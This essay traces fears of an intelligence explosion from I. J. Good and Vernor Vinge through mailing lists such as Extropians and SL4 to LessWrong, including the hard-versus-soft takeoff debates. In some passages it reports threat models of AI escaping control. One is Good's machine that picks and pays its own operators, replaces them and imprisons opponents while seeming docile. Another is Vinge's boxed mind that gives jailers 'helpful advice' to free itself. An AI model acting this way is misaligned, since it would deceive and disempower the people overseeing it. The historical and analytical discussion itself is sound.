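# Fear of an intelligence explosion, from early internet forums to formal research

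## What is an intelligence explosion, and who feared one before the internet?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines at an accelerating rate. If the loop ran far enough, it would lead to superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. The British statistician Irving John Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, developed the idea in several papers between 1959 and 1970. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, linked it to what he called the Singularity, the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future hard to foresee. Vinge's term became the better known of the two. From the 1990s on, people argued about both ideas on mailing lists and web forums. Many of them came to worry that a powerful machine would carry out our requests exactly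 as worded and sacrifice whatever we forgot to mention.

### Good's loop

The loop of machines designing better machines first appears near the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture mostly about how the brain is organised and how brains and machines might learn. Good supposed that somebody had built a capable enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, and had set it to work designing a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Whether this led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and he advised: "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

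Good expected the change to come quickly because he thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near some critical size. The world would then go from having no very good machines to having a great many in a very short time. Later writers call this passage from human-level to superhuman AI the takeoff. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, and a soft one lasts years or decades. Good wanted a longer transition, and he favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because he thought it would give people time to adapt.

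Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and that our ancestors had human form for only about a million of them. So a lizard-level machine could probably lead, at many times the expense, to one at the level of a human baby, and a small percentage increase in cost would then produce a baby Newton or better. Its makers would educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good called the resulting scientific progress "explosive", meaning far faster than ever before.

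The most quoted version came next, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

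"Unquestionably" is too strong. The machine is by definition better at design than human engineers, but the definition doesn't specify how hard the next improvement will be. If each generation is a tenth better than the one before and takes a tenth less time to design, intelligence grows faster and faster without limit. But if the first gain is a tenth and every later gain is half the size of the last, the machines level off a little over a fifth above where they started, however many generations they go through. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most persistent of the later writers on the subject, called the missing quantity the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

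Good recognised that the loop might stall at some ceiling on machine intelligence, but he thought this unlikely. In a note to the 1962 essay, he wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would face insurmountable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. He preferred more ordinary explanations of why people are not cleverer, such as the risk of becoming top-heavy. In a comment printed after the essay, an editor added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

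Good's condition about docility requires us to trust the machine before we know how to make it trustworthy, because he expected the machine itself to tell us how to control it. He did not dwell on this problem in 1965. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He suggested that the machine's value might be a "megakeynes", a million times what one economist had estimated John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world, though he added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

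B. V. Bowden objected on British television in 1962 that people can already make human brains more cheaply by having children. Good replied that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary intellect could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the money. Good's forecasts have proved too early. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century.

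By 1970 Good was giving the dangers more weight. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed that people start an association to deal with them. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the relevant passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophe. Good hoped that the implications and safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. He also answered the suggestion that we could always switch the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots, ridicule its opponents, and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that we must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as we should with politicians. This goes well beyond requiring the machine to be docile, since it could appear docile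 while arranging who operates it.

### Before Good

Fear of being overtaken by machines is much older than the idea of machines that improve themselves. *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines" on 13 June 1863, as Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* recounts. Butler argued that people were giving machines more self-regulating power every day, that this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans, and that humans would eventually become the inferior race. He recommended destroying every machine. But in the passages that Muehlhauser quotes, the machines get better only because people keep improving them, which people could stop doing.

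John von Neumann came closer to describing a mechanism. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he considered automata that build other automata. Below a certain level of complexity, he thought, an automaton can build only simpler ones. Above that level, it can build automata more complex than itself, which can then do the same, and he too called the process "explosive". He made no prediction about human affairs. In 1951, Turing predicted that machine thinking, once started, would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control.

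Good combined the ideas of a machine that redesigns machines, a runaway increase in intelligence, and an outcome that could be either utopia or extermination. He traced his version back further than 1959, to a book review he had published in 1951. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, also worried about what such machines would aim at, and by 1960 he was warning that we had better be sure of the purposes we put into them.

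### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gave the subject its deadline. He presented the essay, usually known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. Within thirty years, it begins, we will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and shortly afterwards the human era will end. He saw four ways of getting there:

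- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces so intimate that we could reasonably count the people using them as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Three of the four depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That range still has a few years left, while Good's has already passed.

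Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue that the outcome was unforeseeable. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would leave us about as far behind as we have left the animals. Vinge, a science-fiction writer himself, had seen writers in the field who tried to extrapolate carefully keep running into what he called an opaque wall across the future.

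Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind, and speed mattered less. A dog's mind running at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life would probably not produce one human insight. If a strongly superhuman mind is as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, our guesses about what it would do are very unreliable. Vinge admitted that he could offer only analogies.

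Vinge thought even the weak kind could defeat the obvious safeguards. He compared it to a person locked in a house with limited access to the outside, whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" for the jailers that happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able, and competitors would build unrestricted machines. He expected the same competitive pressure to defeat any ban. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, a writer named Cade made a similar argument in 1966. Cade argued that any nation that handed its policy over to a superior machine would come to dominate the rest, so sooner or later some nation would do it.

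Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits. This is a fair criticism of the 1965 paper but less fair to Good himself, who had written about extermination in 1959 and about machines outwitting their operators in 1970. Vinge did not list those papers among his sources.

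Vinge also described what we should see if he was wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, so the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. If so, nobody would be able to automate the design work needed to keep improving hardware, and progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving us with very powerful machines but no intelligence explosion.

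### Three ideas under one name

Vinge's essay runs together three claims that people can accept or reject separately, and the forums inherited the mixture.

One idea is that technology keeps accelerating. Von Neumann seems to have meant this when he spoke of progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, as his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. Vinge noticed that von Neumann was talking about ordinary progress. Such acceleration doesn't require a superhuman mind, but Vinge thought that without one we would get a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

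Unforeseeability is a claim about the limits of our predictions once something smarter than us is making the decisions. It requires a superhuman intellect but not a loop of self-improvement. If biologists bred one generation of people as far above us in intelligence as we are above dogs, and the process stopped there, Vinge's limit on prediction would still apply.

Recursive self-improvement is Good's loop, in which each machine designs a better successor or improves itself. Decades of faster chips are the usual evidence for acceleration, but they support recursive self-improvement only weakly, because human engineers designed them and greater speed alone does not enable a chip to design chips. Good thought the result of the loop would depend on the aim that people gave the machines. If so, anyone who knew the aim could predict something about the result, even without being able to follow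 the steps.

This leads to a practical disagreement. If Good was right, the main job is to choose the aim well. Vinge expected the new era to be deeply strange however cleverly and benignly people brought it about, which makes careful design look less useful, though he also held that we are free to set the initial conditions. All three claims were up for discussion when commentators debated his essay in 1998.

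### Two meanings of "strong AI"

Forum writers used "strong AI" for a machine with general ability at or above the human level. The philosopher John Searle had earlier used the phrase in his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, which he rejected. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The man's answers could pass for those of a native speaker, yet he would understand none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

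Even if Searle's argument succeeds, it gives little reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion could happen. His imaginary room answers questions well, and Good's loop only requires a machine that can do the same for questions about machine design. Vinge missed this when he listed Searle among the critics whose arguments, if valid, might mean that we never see a Singularity. Good had been more careful. When people said in the early 1960s that machines could have no motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel after all.

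He did think consciousness affected how good the outcome would be. In 1970 he wrote that if machines without consciousness replaced us, their society might carry on in complex and interesting ways, but nobody would be there to take an interest. He gave this "zombie" world a utility of zero and ranked it above the many human societies where most people had lived in misery.

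## Who discussed runaway AI online, and what did they want done?

The people who first argued about an intelligence explosion online mostly wanted advanced technology to arrive soon. As the discussion spread from their mailing lists to larger websites, sceptics, programmers and science-fiction fans joined in. By the early 2000s, the three main proposals for dealing with the danger were to give up the technology, to regulate it, and to build a safe machine before anyone else built an unsafe one.

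### From the Extropians to LessWrong

The Extropians list opened in 1991. Its members were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, describes them as libertarians and optimists about technology. The prominent members he names include Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. They discussed AI among many other subjects, including Mars, morality, politics and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). In 1995 Drexler and six other Extropians estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. When Tabarrok read the archive, he was constantly surprised by how much of the modern AI debate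 the list had already covered in 1996.

Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, had a more academic side. Every month, Ric Crabbe of the United States Naval Academy and his colleague Amit Dubey posted a six-part guide, *Artificial Intelligence FAQ* (Crabbe and Dubey, 2004), to the group comp.ai. But the AI groups also attracted so much spam and so many cranks that a UK-based AI developer who used the name Starglider gave up on them. Starglider wrote in *Mini-FAQ on Artificial Intelligence* that reading the groups was "like straining a sewer for lost diamonds".

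Yudkowsky started the SL4 list around 2000 for people who already took the Singularity seriously. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of his scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate without being shocked. Level 0 is the technology of everyday life, and level 4 is the Singularity and whatever follows it. Members could therefore skip the question of whether superintelligence was possible and argue about how to make it safe. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wrote to the list that most members wanted governments to leave AI alone, and he argued against that view.

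The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil hosted a board called Mind-X on his website, where visitors discussed his ideas and those of other futurists. Kurzweil was more hopeful than many SL4 members. He based his forecasts on long-running trends in computing and predicted the Singularity for about 2045. Starglider dismissed graphs of technological change and cared instead about how far and how fast AI would improve once somebody had built the first general AI.

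Slashdot, a technology news site where readers comment under each story, had a larger and less committed audience. Many of its readers were programmers who favoured free software and distrusted big software companies, but they shared no position on AI. In May 1999 one reader objected that people can already improve themselves, yet human intelligence isn't growing exponentially. Another expected an AI's motives to depend on what its makers put into it, and said that the most common emergent behaviour is a bug. In April 2000 an anonymous reader asked an AI researcher whether machines might threaten humankind.

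Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, began in 2006, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. LessWrong, a community site built around Yudkowsky's posts, followed in 2009 and came to include a wider range of political views than the Extropians had. Its members wanted to reason better about everything, and Yudkowsky hoped that some would go on to work on AI. Starglider saw the logic of recruiting "highly rational people" this way but found it a bit dubious. A LessWrong commenter later complained that people on the site could handle the philosophy of AI but rarely discussed how to build it, and cited Starglider's thread as an example of what was missing.

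### Gaps in the archives

Sources disagree about whether the Extropians' early posts are public. Muehlhauser wrote in his timeline that subscribers had agreed to keep the pre-1998 discussions private, and that publishing them would require everyone's permission. But a public copy of the archive includes posts from 1996 and 1997, and Tabarrok describes discussions from 1996. Perhaps the subscribers did agree to privacy and somebody put some of the posts online anyway. The public copy lacks the first five years of posts.

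The archives have a later gap too, of about a year and a half, around the time the list ran into technical trouble and moved to a new platform. The site that held the old messages was also set up to keep search engines from indexing them, so for years a web search for an early argument would have missed it.

The old archive holds about 130,000 messages from roughly 2,000 authors, an average of 65 each, though a few people may have written constantly and many only once. The same people also posted to several lists. In June 2006, Hibbard posted one reply to Yudkowsky on SL4, the World Transhumanist Association's list, the Extropians' new list and a list about general AI (Hibbard, 2006, *Two draft papers*). A count of messages across those archives would include that reply four times.

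The archives are good evidence that someone had made an argument by a certain date, but poor evidence of how many people believed it. They don't record the views of readers who disagreed silently, or of people who found the subject silly and went elsewhere. Tabarrok's list of prominent members is also biased, because it consists of people who later became well known.

### Give it up, build it first or regulate it

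Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, became the best-known advocate of giving up the technology when *Wired* magazine published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. Samuel Butler had recommended something similar in 1863, but Joy was a leading figure in the industry he wanted to restrain. Hibbard thought a ban was technically impossible and politically unlikely. He expected voters to struggle to agree on where to stop, because each step in AI would create wealth and relieve people of work. He also thought outlaws would find AI easier to build as the technology matured, and that only a worldwide halt to technological progress could prevent them. Hibbard noted that Joy was also pessimistic about a ban, because people would want the benefits.

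The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, wanted to build a Friendly AI first. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to have goals that benefit humans. In his 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why*, he argued that, by default, researchers with shallow insights would build the AI that runs away. Its values might drift as it improved itself haphazardly, until it was clever enough to improve itself reliably and its values became permanently fixed. To make a Friendly AI, its builders would need deep insight before this process began.

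If Yudkowsky was right, a ban that stopped careful builders but missed careless ones would do more harm than good. Starglider thought regulation would have that effect. He doubted that officials would listen, and expected them to misunderstand if they did. He also thought that no rule would be global, and that making the research illegal might make it more attractive, particularly to young people. But trying to build the machine first is also dangerous, because success encourages imitators. Starglider planned to win support with impressive demonstrations, and he admitted a big risk that they would draw more people into building unfriendly AI.

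Hibbard wanted governments to allow AI and regulate it. He expected the public to demand this as soon as machines began surprising people with their intelligence, because science fiction had prepared everyone for the danger. Governments would then be no more likely to permit unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He thought regulation before then would do more harm than good, since researchers had many experiments but nothing close to real intelligence.

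He also went through the objections he expected from the list:

- Officials would be too stupid to understand the designs. Hibbard replied that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to prove their machines safe to the regulators.
- Regulation would slow the honest projects and let a secret one win. Hibbard thought secrecy would slow a rogue project more, because it would have to hide its large computers, its staff and its network access. Meanwhile the United States might fund a safe project on a huge scale. He pointed out that its defence budget alone was $400 billion.
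- Some countries might not regulate at all. Hibbard called this "a disturbing problem". He hoped that the number of non-democracies would go on shrinking and that democracies, being richer, would get to a safe machine first.

The last of these replies is the weakest, because it relies on a political trend that has not lasted. The dispute over rogue projects depends on how much computing power AI requires. Hibbard believed that real machine intelligence would need much faster computers than researchers were using. Starglider thought existing hardware was almost certainly good enough, and that AI research required only a PC and a good computer science library. If Starglider was right, inspectors would have nothing to look for. The leading AI systems of the 2020s have needed enormous data centres, so Hibbard's view has held up better so far. Inspectors who found such a project might still be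 unable to judge its safety.

The case for regulation depended as much on the speed of AI progress as on hardware. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, said that regulation and careful peer review could help in a soft (gradual) takeoff, while much of what the Singularity Institute said was more relevant to a hard (sudden) one. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, partly because he thought a machine would need long experience to learn good judgement. He accepted that regulation would come too late if the change was too fast for governments to react.

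Hibbard wanted regulators to require AI systems to value human happiness, and he and Yudkowsky argued over that idea for years. He also kept pressing for public oversight. In February 2017 he responded in his running notes, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, to the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from a conference in California. He wanted the principles to require transparency about the purpose and means of advanced AI systems.

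### The Sysop

Around 2001 Yudkowsky suggested that a Friendly superintelligence, if built first, should act as a "Sysop", short for system operator, the person who administers a shared computer. It would manage the physical world somewhat as an operating system manages a computer. People could do as they liked, but the Sysop would stop them from harming each other.

In a May 2001 mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky, Samantha Atkins complained that a fast route to the Singularity assumed "a lot of 'friggin magic'", because somebody would have to build a superintelligence and also make it wise and Friendly. Yudkowsky replied that the fast route only required an AI to pass some threshold, after which it would soon become superintelligent. He saw no connection between this and Friendliness. He called the idea that an AI would reach human level and then stay there for fifty years "screamingly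 anthropomorphic".

In *making microsingularities*, Atkins (2001) answered that a slower Singularity would probably be much better for humankind, or at least less cataclysmic. She conceded that this might be wishful thinking, and her preference is not evidence that events will go slowly. But she also doubted that anyone could make such a machine both Friendly and wise in the time Yudkowsky had in mind. Speed matters to this second point because a faster takeoff leaves less time to get the goals right.

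Atkins's last objection would apply even to a Sysop that worked. Many people, Extropians among them, were uncomfortable with the idea of a Sysop coming to save everybody, and she didn't believe most of the human race would be happy with the arrangement. Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff doesn't answer this objection. A supporter could reply that the only alternative is catastrophe, which would be far worse than public discomfort, but Atkins thought Yudkowsky was too quick to dismiss other alternatives.

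### Lay readers question an insider

In 2009 Starglider took these arguments to stardestroyer.net, a forum that grew out of a website comparing the military power of *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*. He was technical director of a small company developing software to automate programming, and had been a research associate at the Singularity Institute in 2004 and 2005. Members had been sending him private questions about AI, three of them after a thread called "Robots Learn to Lie". He posted 43 answers together, then 14 more for people who wanted to put AI in their fiction. Because he chose and sometimes paraphrased the questions, the opening posts reflect his views more than his readers', which are clearer in the replies.

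About half of the first 43 questions were about how to get into the field, such as what to read, what to study and whether to take a master's degree. Starglider's answers were discouraging. He guessed that there were fewer than a thousand paid jobs in general AI in the world, and he warned that the field tended to destroy lives and families. He thought more than 90 per cent of the people working on general AI were unfit to lead a project because they ignored safety. He had entered the field himself because he thought the outcome was life or death for humanity, and he had expected it to ruin him financially. He also criticised his old employer, the Singularity Institute. He told a would-be donor that a charity should produce publications and demonstrations, and that the institute had recently been doing badly at that.

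A reader called Serafina asked why an "evil AI" would eventually arise if nobody specifically researched friendly ones. Starglider replied that people would build one, almost certainly by accident, because many teams were trying to make general AI and most took no serious precautions. He saw no way to stop these teams short of destroying technological civilisation. Serafina accepted this. Another reader, Zixinus, admitted that he didn't understand how to make an AI friendly, and Starglider told him that nobody else did either.

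Another reader, Surlethe, asked how likely it was that a friendly AI would decide people were better off in a computer-generated heaven, then hunt them down and forcibly upload them (copy their minds into a computer). Starglider called that a design failure, assuming the designer agreed that forced uploading was always wrong. He preferred not to ban it explicitly, because needing a ban would suggest that the AI's general goals were faulty. He said a well-designed AI would respect people's wishes unless they were doing themselves severe harm. The designers would define "severe harm" at first, and might later leave the definition to a large majority of humanity.

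Atkins had worried about something close to this. A few programmers would decide, at least for some time, when a machine could overrule people for their own good. Starglider's answer depends on those programmers having the right values as well as the right skills.

Junghalli asked whether an AI made to serve humanity would be a slave, and whether it would come to resent its inferiors. Starglider answered that resentment is a very human emotion that an AI would be unlikely to have unless somebody put it there. He argued that slavery means forcing your desires on a being at the expense of desires it already has, and that a machine built with no emotions, no wish to grow and no special concern for itself would have nothing to suppress. Serafina tried to support him by comparing this to raising a child to be kind. He rejected the comparison because a child has hopes of its own, and training one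 to enjoy servitude would be brainwashing.

He applied the same standard to machines. He thought that hacking an AI based on neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, until it acted subservient would be as bad as brainwashing a child, and even less likely to work. His defence therefore covered only AI systems whose designers had written their goals explicitly, and would not cover the leading systems of the 2020s, which are neural networks.

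Starglider had said that nobody would have precise odds of success at launch, and that in practice a team would check its proofs for months and hope it had missed nothing. Kwizard wanted something "a bit less unnerving" than hope. He pointed out that waiting for more certainty gives somebody else time to launch an unfriendly AI, so the builders need to know in advance when to stop checking. Starglider agreed about the trade-off and asked if he had a better idea. Starglider added only that the unfinished AI should help with the checking, as far as its makers could allow without setting off an early takeoff. They would then be relying partly on the AI to judge its own safety, much as Good had relied on his machine to explain how to control it.

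## Would a self-improving machine run away from its makers?

The faster a machine improves, the less time its makers have to find and correct mistakes in its goals. People on the Extropians list argued for years about how fast AI would improve, usually by comparing it with other things that grow, such as chip speeds, economies or the human brain. Economists have since reduced much of the disagreement to the value of one number, and by 2026 they had enough data to estimate it roughly.

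### September 1998

Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any one topic properly. So he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. An open discussion ran on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. The main exchanges are in 15 selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

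Vinge had argued that machines would soon run simulations faster than brains can, and that progress would then look almost vertical from a human point of view. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He saw two problems with this idea if progress means growth in world output. Growth had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years ending about a century ago, although human brains had not become faster. And over the last century, computer processors had become much faster, but growth had not sped up much.

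Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered the first objection by saying that many things affect progress and that powerful computers could still be one of them. He answered the second by saying that the world might not yet have enough computing power to matter. If computing power kept growing at the current rate, it would overtake the total brainpower of humanity within a few decades, and later exceed it thousands and then millions of times over. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor.

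Hanson answered that this would give a doubling about every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That concedes a lot, because an economy that doubled every two years would be a thousand times larger after twenty. But Finney's threshold is also convenient, because until the acceleration arrives, anyone can explain its absence by saying we haven't reached it.

Finney also suggested that economic growth might be the wrong measure. Laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them, with some people pushing ahead while others hung back. Hanson said this was nothing new, because there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement, and the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited growth.

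On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim includes a speed. He did list what he would bet on, from most to least likely, while calling it foolish to bet at all:

1. a very hard takeoff, arising from computing spread finely across many small linked systems;
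2. no Singularity, because people never learn to manage really complex software;
3. a tie between people using computers to amplify their own intelligence and "Metaman", in which humanity and its technology gradually come to work as a single organism.

Hanson had tried to focus the discussion on the views of Vinge, the person most associated with the word "singularity", but he gave up. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote back. He concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhumans. Vinge had dramatic opinions about when this would happen and how fast things would then change, but Hanson said Vinge wouldn't elaborate on them or defend them, which left nothing definite enough to test.

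The complaint is fair about speed. A list that ranks a near-instant takeoff first and no takeoff second is little help in planning for the future. But Vinge's claim about understanding did have some content, and Finney had already examined it. Vinge liked to say that we would be to superhumans as animals are to us. Finney pointed out that butterflies cannot understand people but do avoid large animals, which helps protect them from people, and that lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from humans. In the same way, we might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts.

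### Do the good ideas run out?

Yudkowsky was more willing to defend a mechanism. Hanson said that the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth was a passage in Yudkowsky's essay "Staring Into the Singularity". Computers double in speed every two years while humans design them. Suppose computers as clever as humans take over the design work and need two years for the next doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the same amount of thinking takes one year, then six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, after which computing speed is infinite.

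Hanson asked whose work was supposed to set the pace of hardware progress. If it was all of humanity's, progress should have sped up as the world's population tripled since 1930, and it hadn't. If it was only hardware researchers', there were far more of them than fifty years earlier, and he thought the doubling time had not shortened to match, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also didn't think hiring twice as many researchers the next year would halve the doubling time.

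Damien Sullivan, another member, thought the loop already existed, because engineers use each chip to design a faster one. He accepted that computers would take over more of the work, but asked, "would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why."

Yudkowsky replied that he had written the passage to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider the scenario plausible. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to make the actual process faster. He added that with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities in five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He explained that he believed this would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it." This is weak evidence,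 and he never received help on that scale.

Yudkowsky's better argument was about what he called a seed AI, a program built to improve its own code. He and Hanson had been discussing it since 8 September. In a passage that Hanson (1998) quoted, Yudkowsky described a "Transcend Point", after which each gain in intelligence lets the AI improve its code's efficiency enough to produce the next gain, so the process continues. Hanson asked what he based this on, if not on other cases of growing intelligence. Human history suggested to Hanson that people make the easy improvements first, that whole societies improve together, and that most growth comes from many small steps.

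Yudkowsky replied that analogies were inappropriate because there are no self-improving minds in nature. He expected sudden leaps with long bottlenecks between them, because each gain either is enough to sustain the next or isn't. He still drew analogies to the sudden appearance of the Cro-Magnons and to the history of AI, which he described as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures".

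Hanson wrote that if half a dozen insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He also argued that the Cro-Magnons' numbers did not rise a hundredfold in a few years, and that breakthroughs like theirs had at most raised the rate of growth. Hanson expected growth to speed up again, but he thought this gave little support to stories about "AI gods in a few weeks".

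Later that month he tried to write Yudkowsky's argument as equations. In them, the AI has some amount of computing power, code efficiency and intelligence, and it can work on improving any of these at a rate that depends on all three. Yudkowsky accepted this with small changes. He assumed that the AI would be unable to design better chips until late in the process, so for most of it the AI would have to alternate between making its code more efficient and making itself more intelligent. He said that for any reasonable version of the equations, the curve is "either flat or sharp".

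Hanson then gave the clearest form of the objection. An AI has a list of ideas for improving itself and starts with the easiest and most promising. As it improves, it can evaluate and carry out each idea faster. But the remaining ideas are worse, so it has to try more of them for each success, and each takes more work. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the problems get harder, and said that this hadn't happened in computer hardware.

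Yudkowsky was delighted ("Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!"). He agreed that any one level of intelligence would produce a burst of ideas and then run dry. But he compared the AI to a climber on a ladder whose arms grow longer at every rung. The climber either can reach the next rung or hangs there until a human helps. He argued that human science advances steadily because it mixes many ordinary minds with an occasional genius, whereas an AI would be a single mind at a single level. If all physicists had the same brain, he suggested, they would get nowhere with gravity until they all became Newton, and no further than Newton until they all became Einstein.

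Hanson said that the same thing would happen with bigger changes. Programmers have a list of ideas for redesigning the AI's whole architecture, and they also try the best ones first. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the levels the AI pushed itself through. He said that a cleverer AI would draw up a new list, and that if it couldn't, it had hit a bottleneck.

By this point they agreed on more than they had at the start. Both thought the items on each list get worse as you work down it. They still disagreed about whether a cleverer mind can keep producing new lists that are good enough, and neither had any measurements.

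### Coding genies

The next spring, members of the list argued about *Geniebusters*, a website by Lyle Burkhead that criticized Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The book describes a "genie machine" that can make whatever people ask for. Burkhead (1999) defined a genie as an entity at least as intelligent as a human that works for free. He thought an entity that intelligent would want wages.

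Burkhead expected nanotechnology to develop step by step over decades, because he thought robots' labour would not be free. He imagined ordering the head of Exxon to build a pipeline from his back yard to the Saudi oil fields, which Exxon could do but obviously wouldn't. He then asked why a company of mite-sized robots with human intelligence and all of Exxon's abilities would obey the same order. If the robots were automatons, somebody would have to program them, and if they made their own decisions, somebody would have to pay them. He didn't deny that technology can feed on itself, but he said in another post that such feedback need not be "runaway" and would go at its own pace.

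McCluskey (1999) distrusted appeals to intuition about future prices, since ten years earlier he would not have believed that search engines or his favourite operating system would be free. He argued that once somebody had made one AI, copying it would cost almost nothing, and supply and demand would bring down the price of intelligence. The economics seems right to me, and the argument also shows what is wrong with the Exxon story. The executives in it refuse because they already want other things, and Burkhead assumed that anything with their abilities would also want other things.

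Burkhead had asked what it would take to write a program that could work as a coder, and whether this would be harder than writing Windows 2000. Yudkowsky, who had skipped to the site's chapters on AI for lack of time, thought that a human-level coder was the wrong thing to imagine. Code would come naturally to an AI, which would do most of its programming almost by reflex. He thought even a "coder drone" that could not act as architect or foreman could outprogram the entire human race. He also believed that such a drone would have motives of its own and would rapidly improve itself.

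Yudkowsky's prediction about a runaway machine doesn't follow from his prediction about the amount of programming. Burkhead accepted that machines would replace many employees, but held that the automated part of the economy would always be inside a larger part that wasn't automated.

### Fast or slow

By 2000, people on the list had begun to split into camps. That September, somebody asked what a slow Singularity could be, and Lorrey (2000) contrasted it with a fast one. In a fast Singularity, the first AI or uploaded mind to surpass humans reaches near-infinite ability within days, weeks or months. In the slow version, which Lorrey thought more likely, people add capabilities to their own minds over a long time, until so little of the original person is biological that the body can die without anybody noticing.

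His definitions combine the speed of the change with the separate question of whether people or machines are changing. An AI could improve slowly, and a small group of augmented people could improve quickly and leave everyone else behind. The combination partly explains why the dispute was heated, since "slow" also meant that we would not be left behind.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone would be left behind. He wrote in May 2001 that he expected the last tribes of hunter-gatherers to join "the transhuman club the same day I do". When Atkins objected that many people were uncomfortable with the idea of a Sysop, Yudkowsky replied that the original question was whether a hard takeoff was possible. If one was possible, he doubted that deliberately going slowly would help much.

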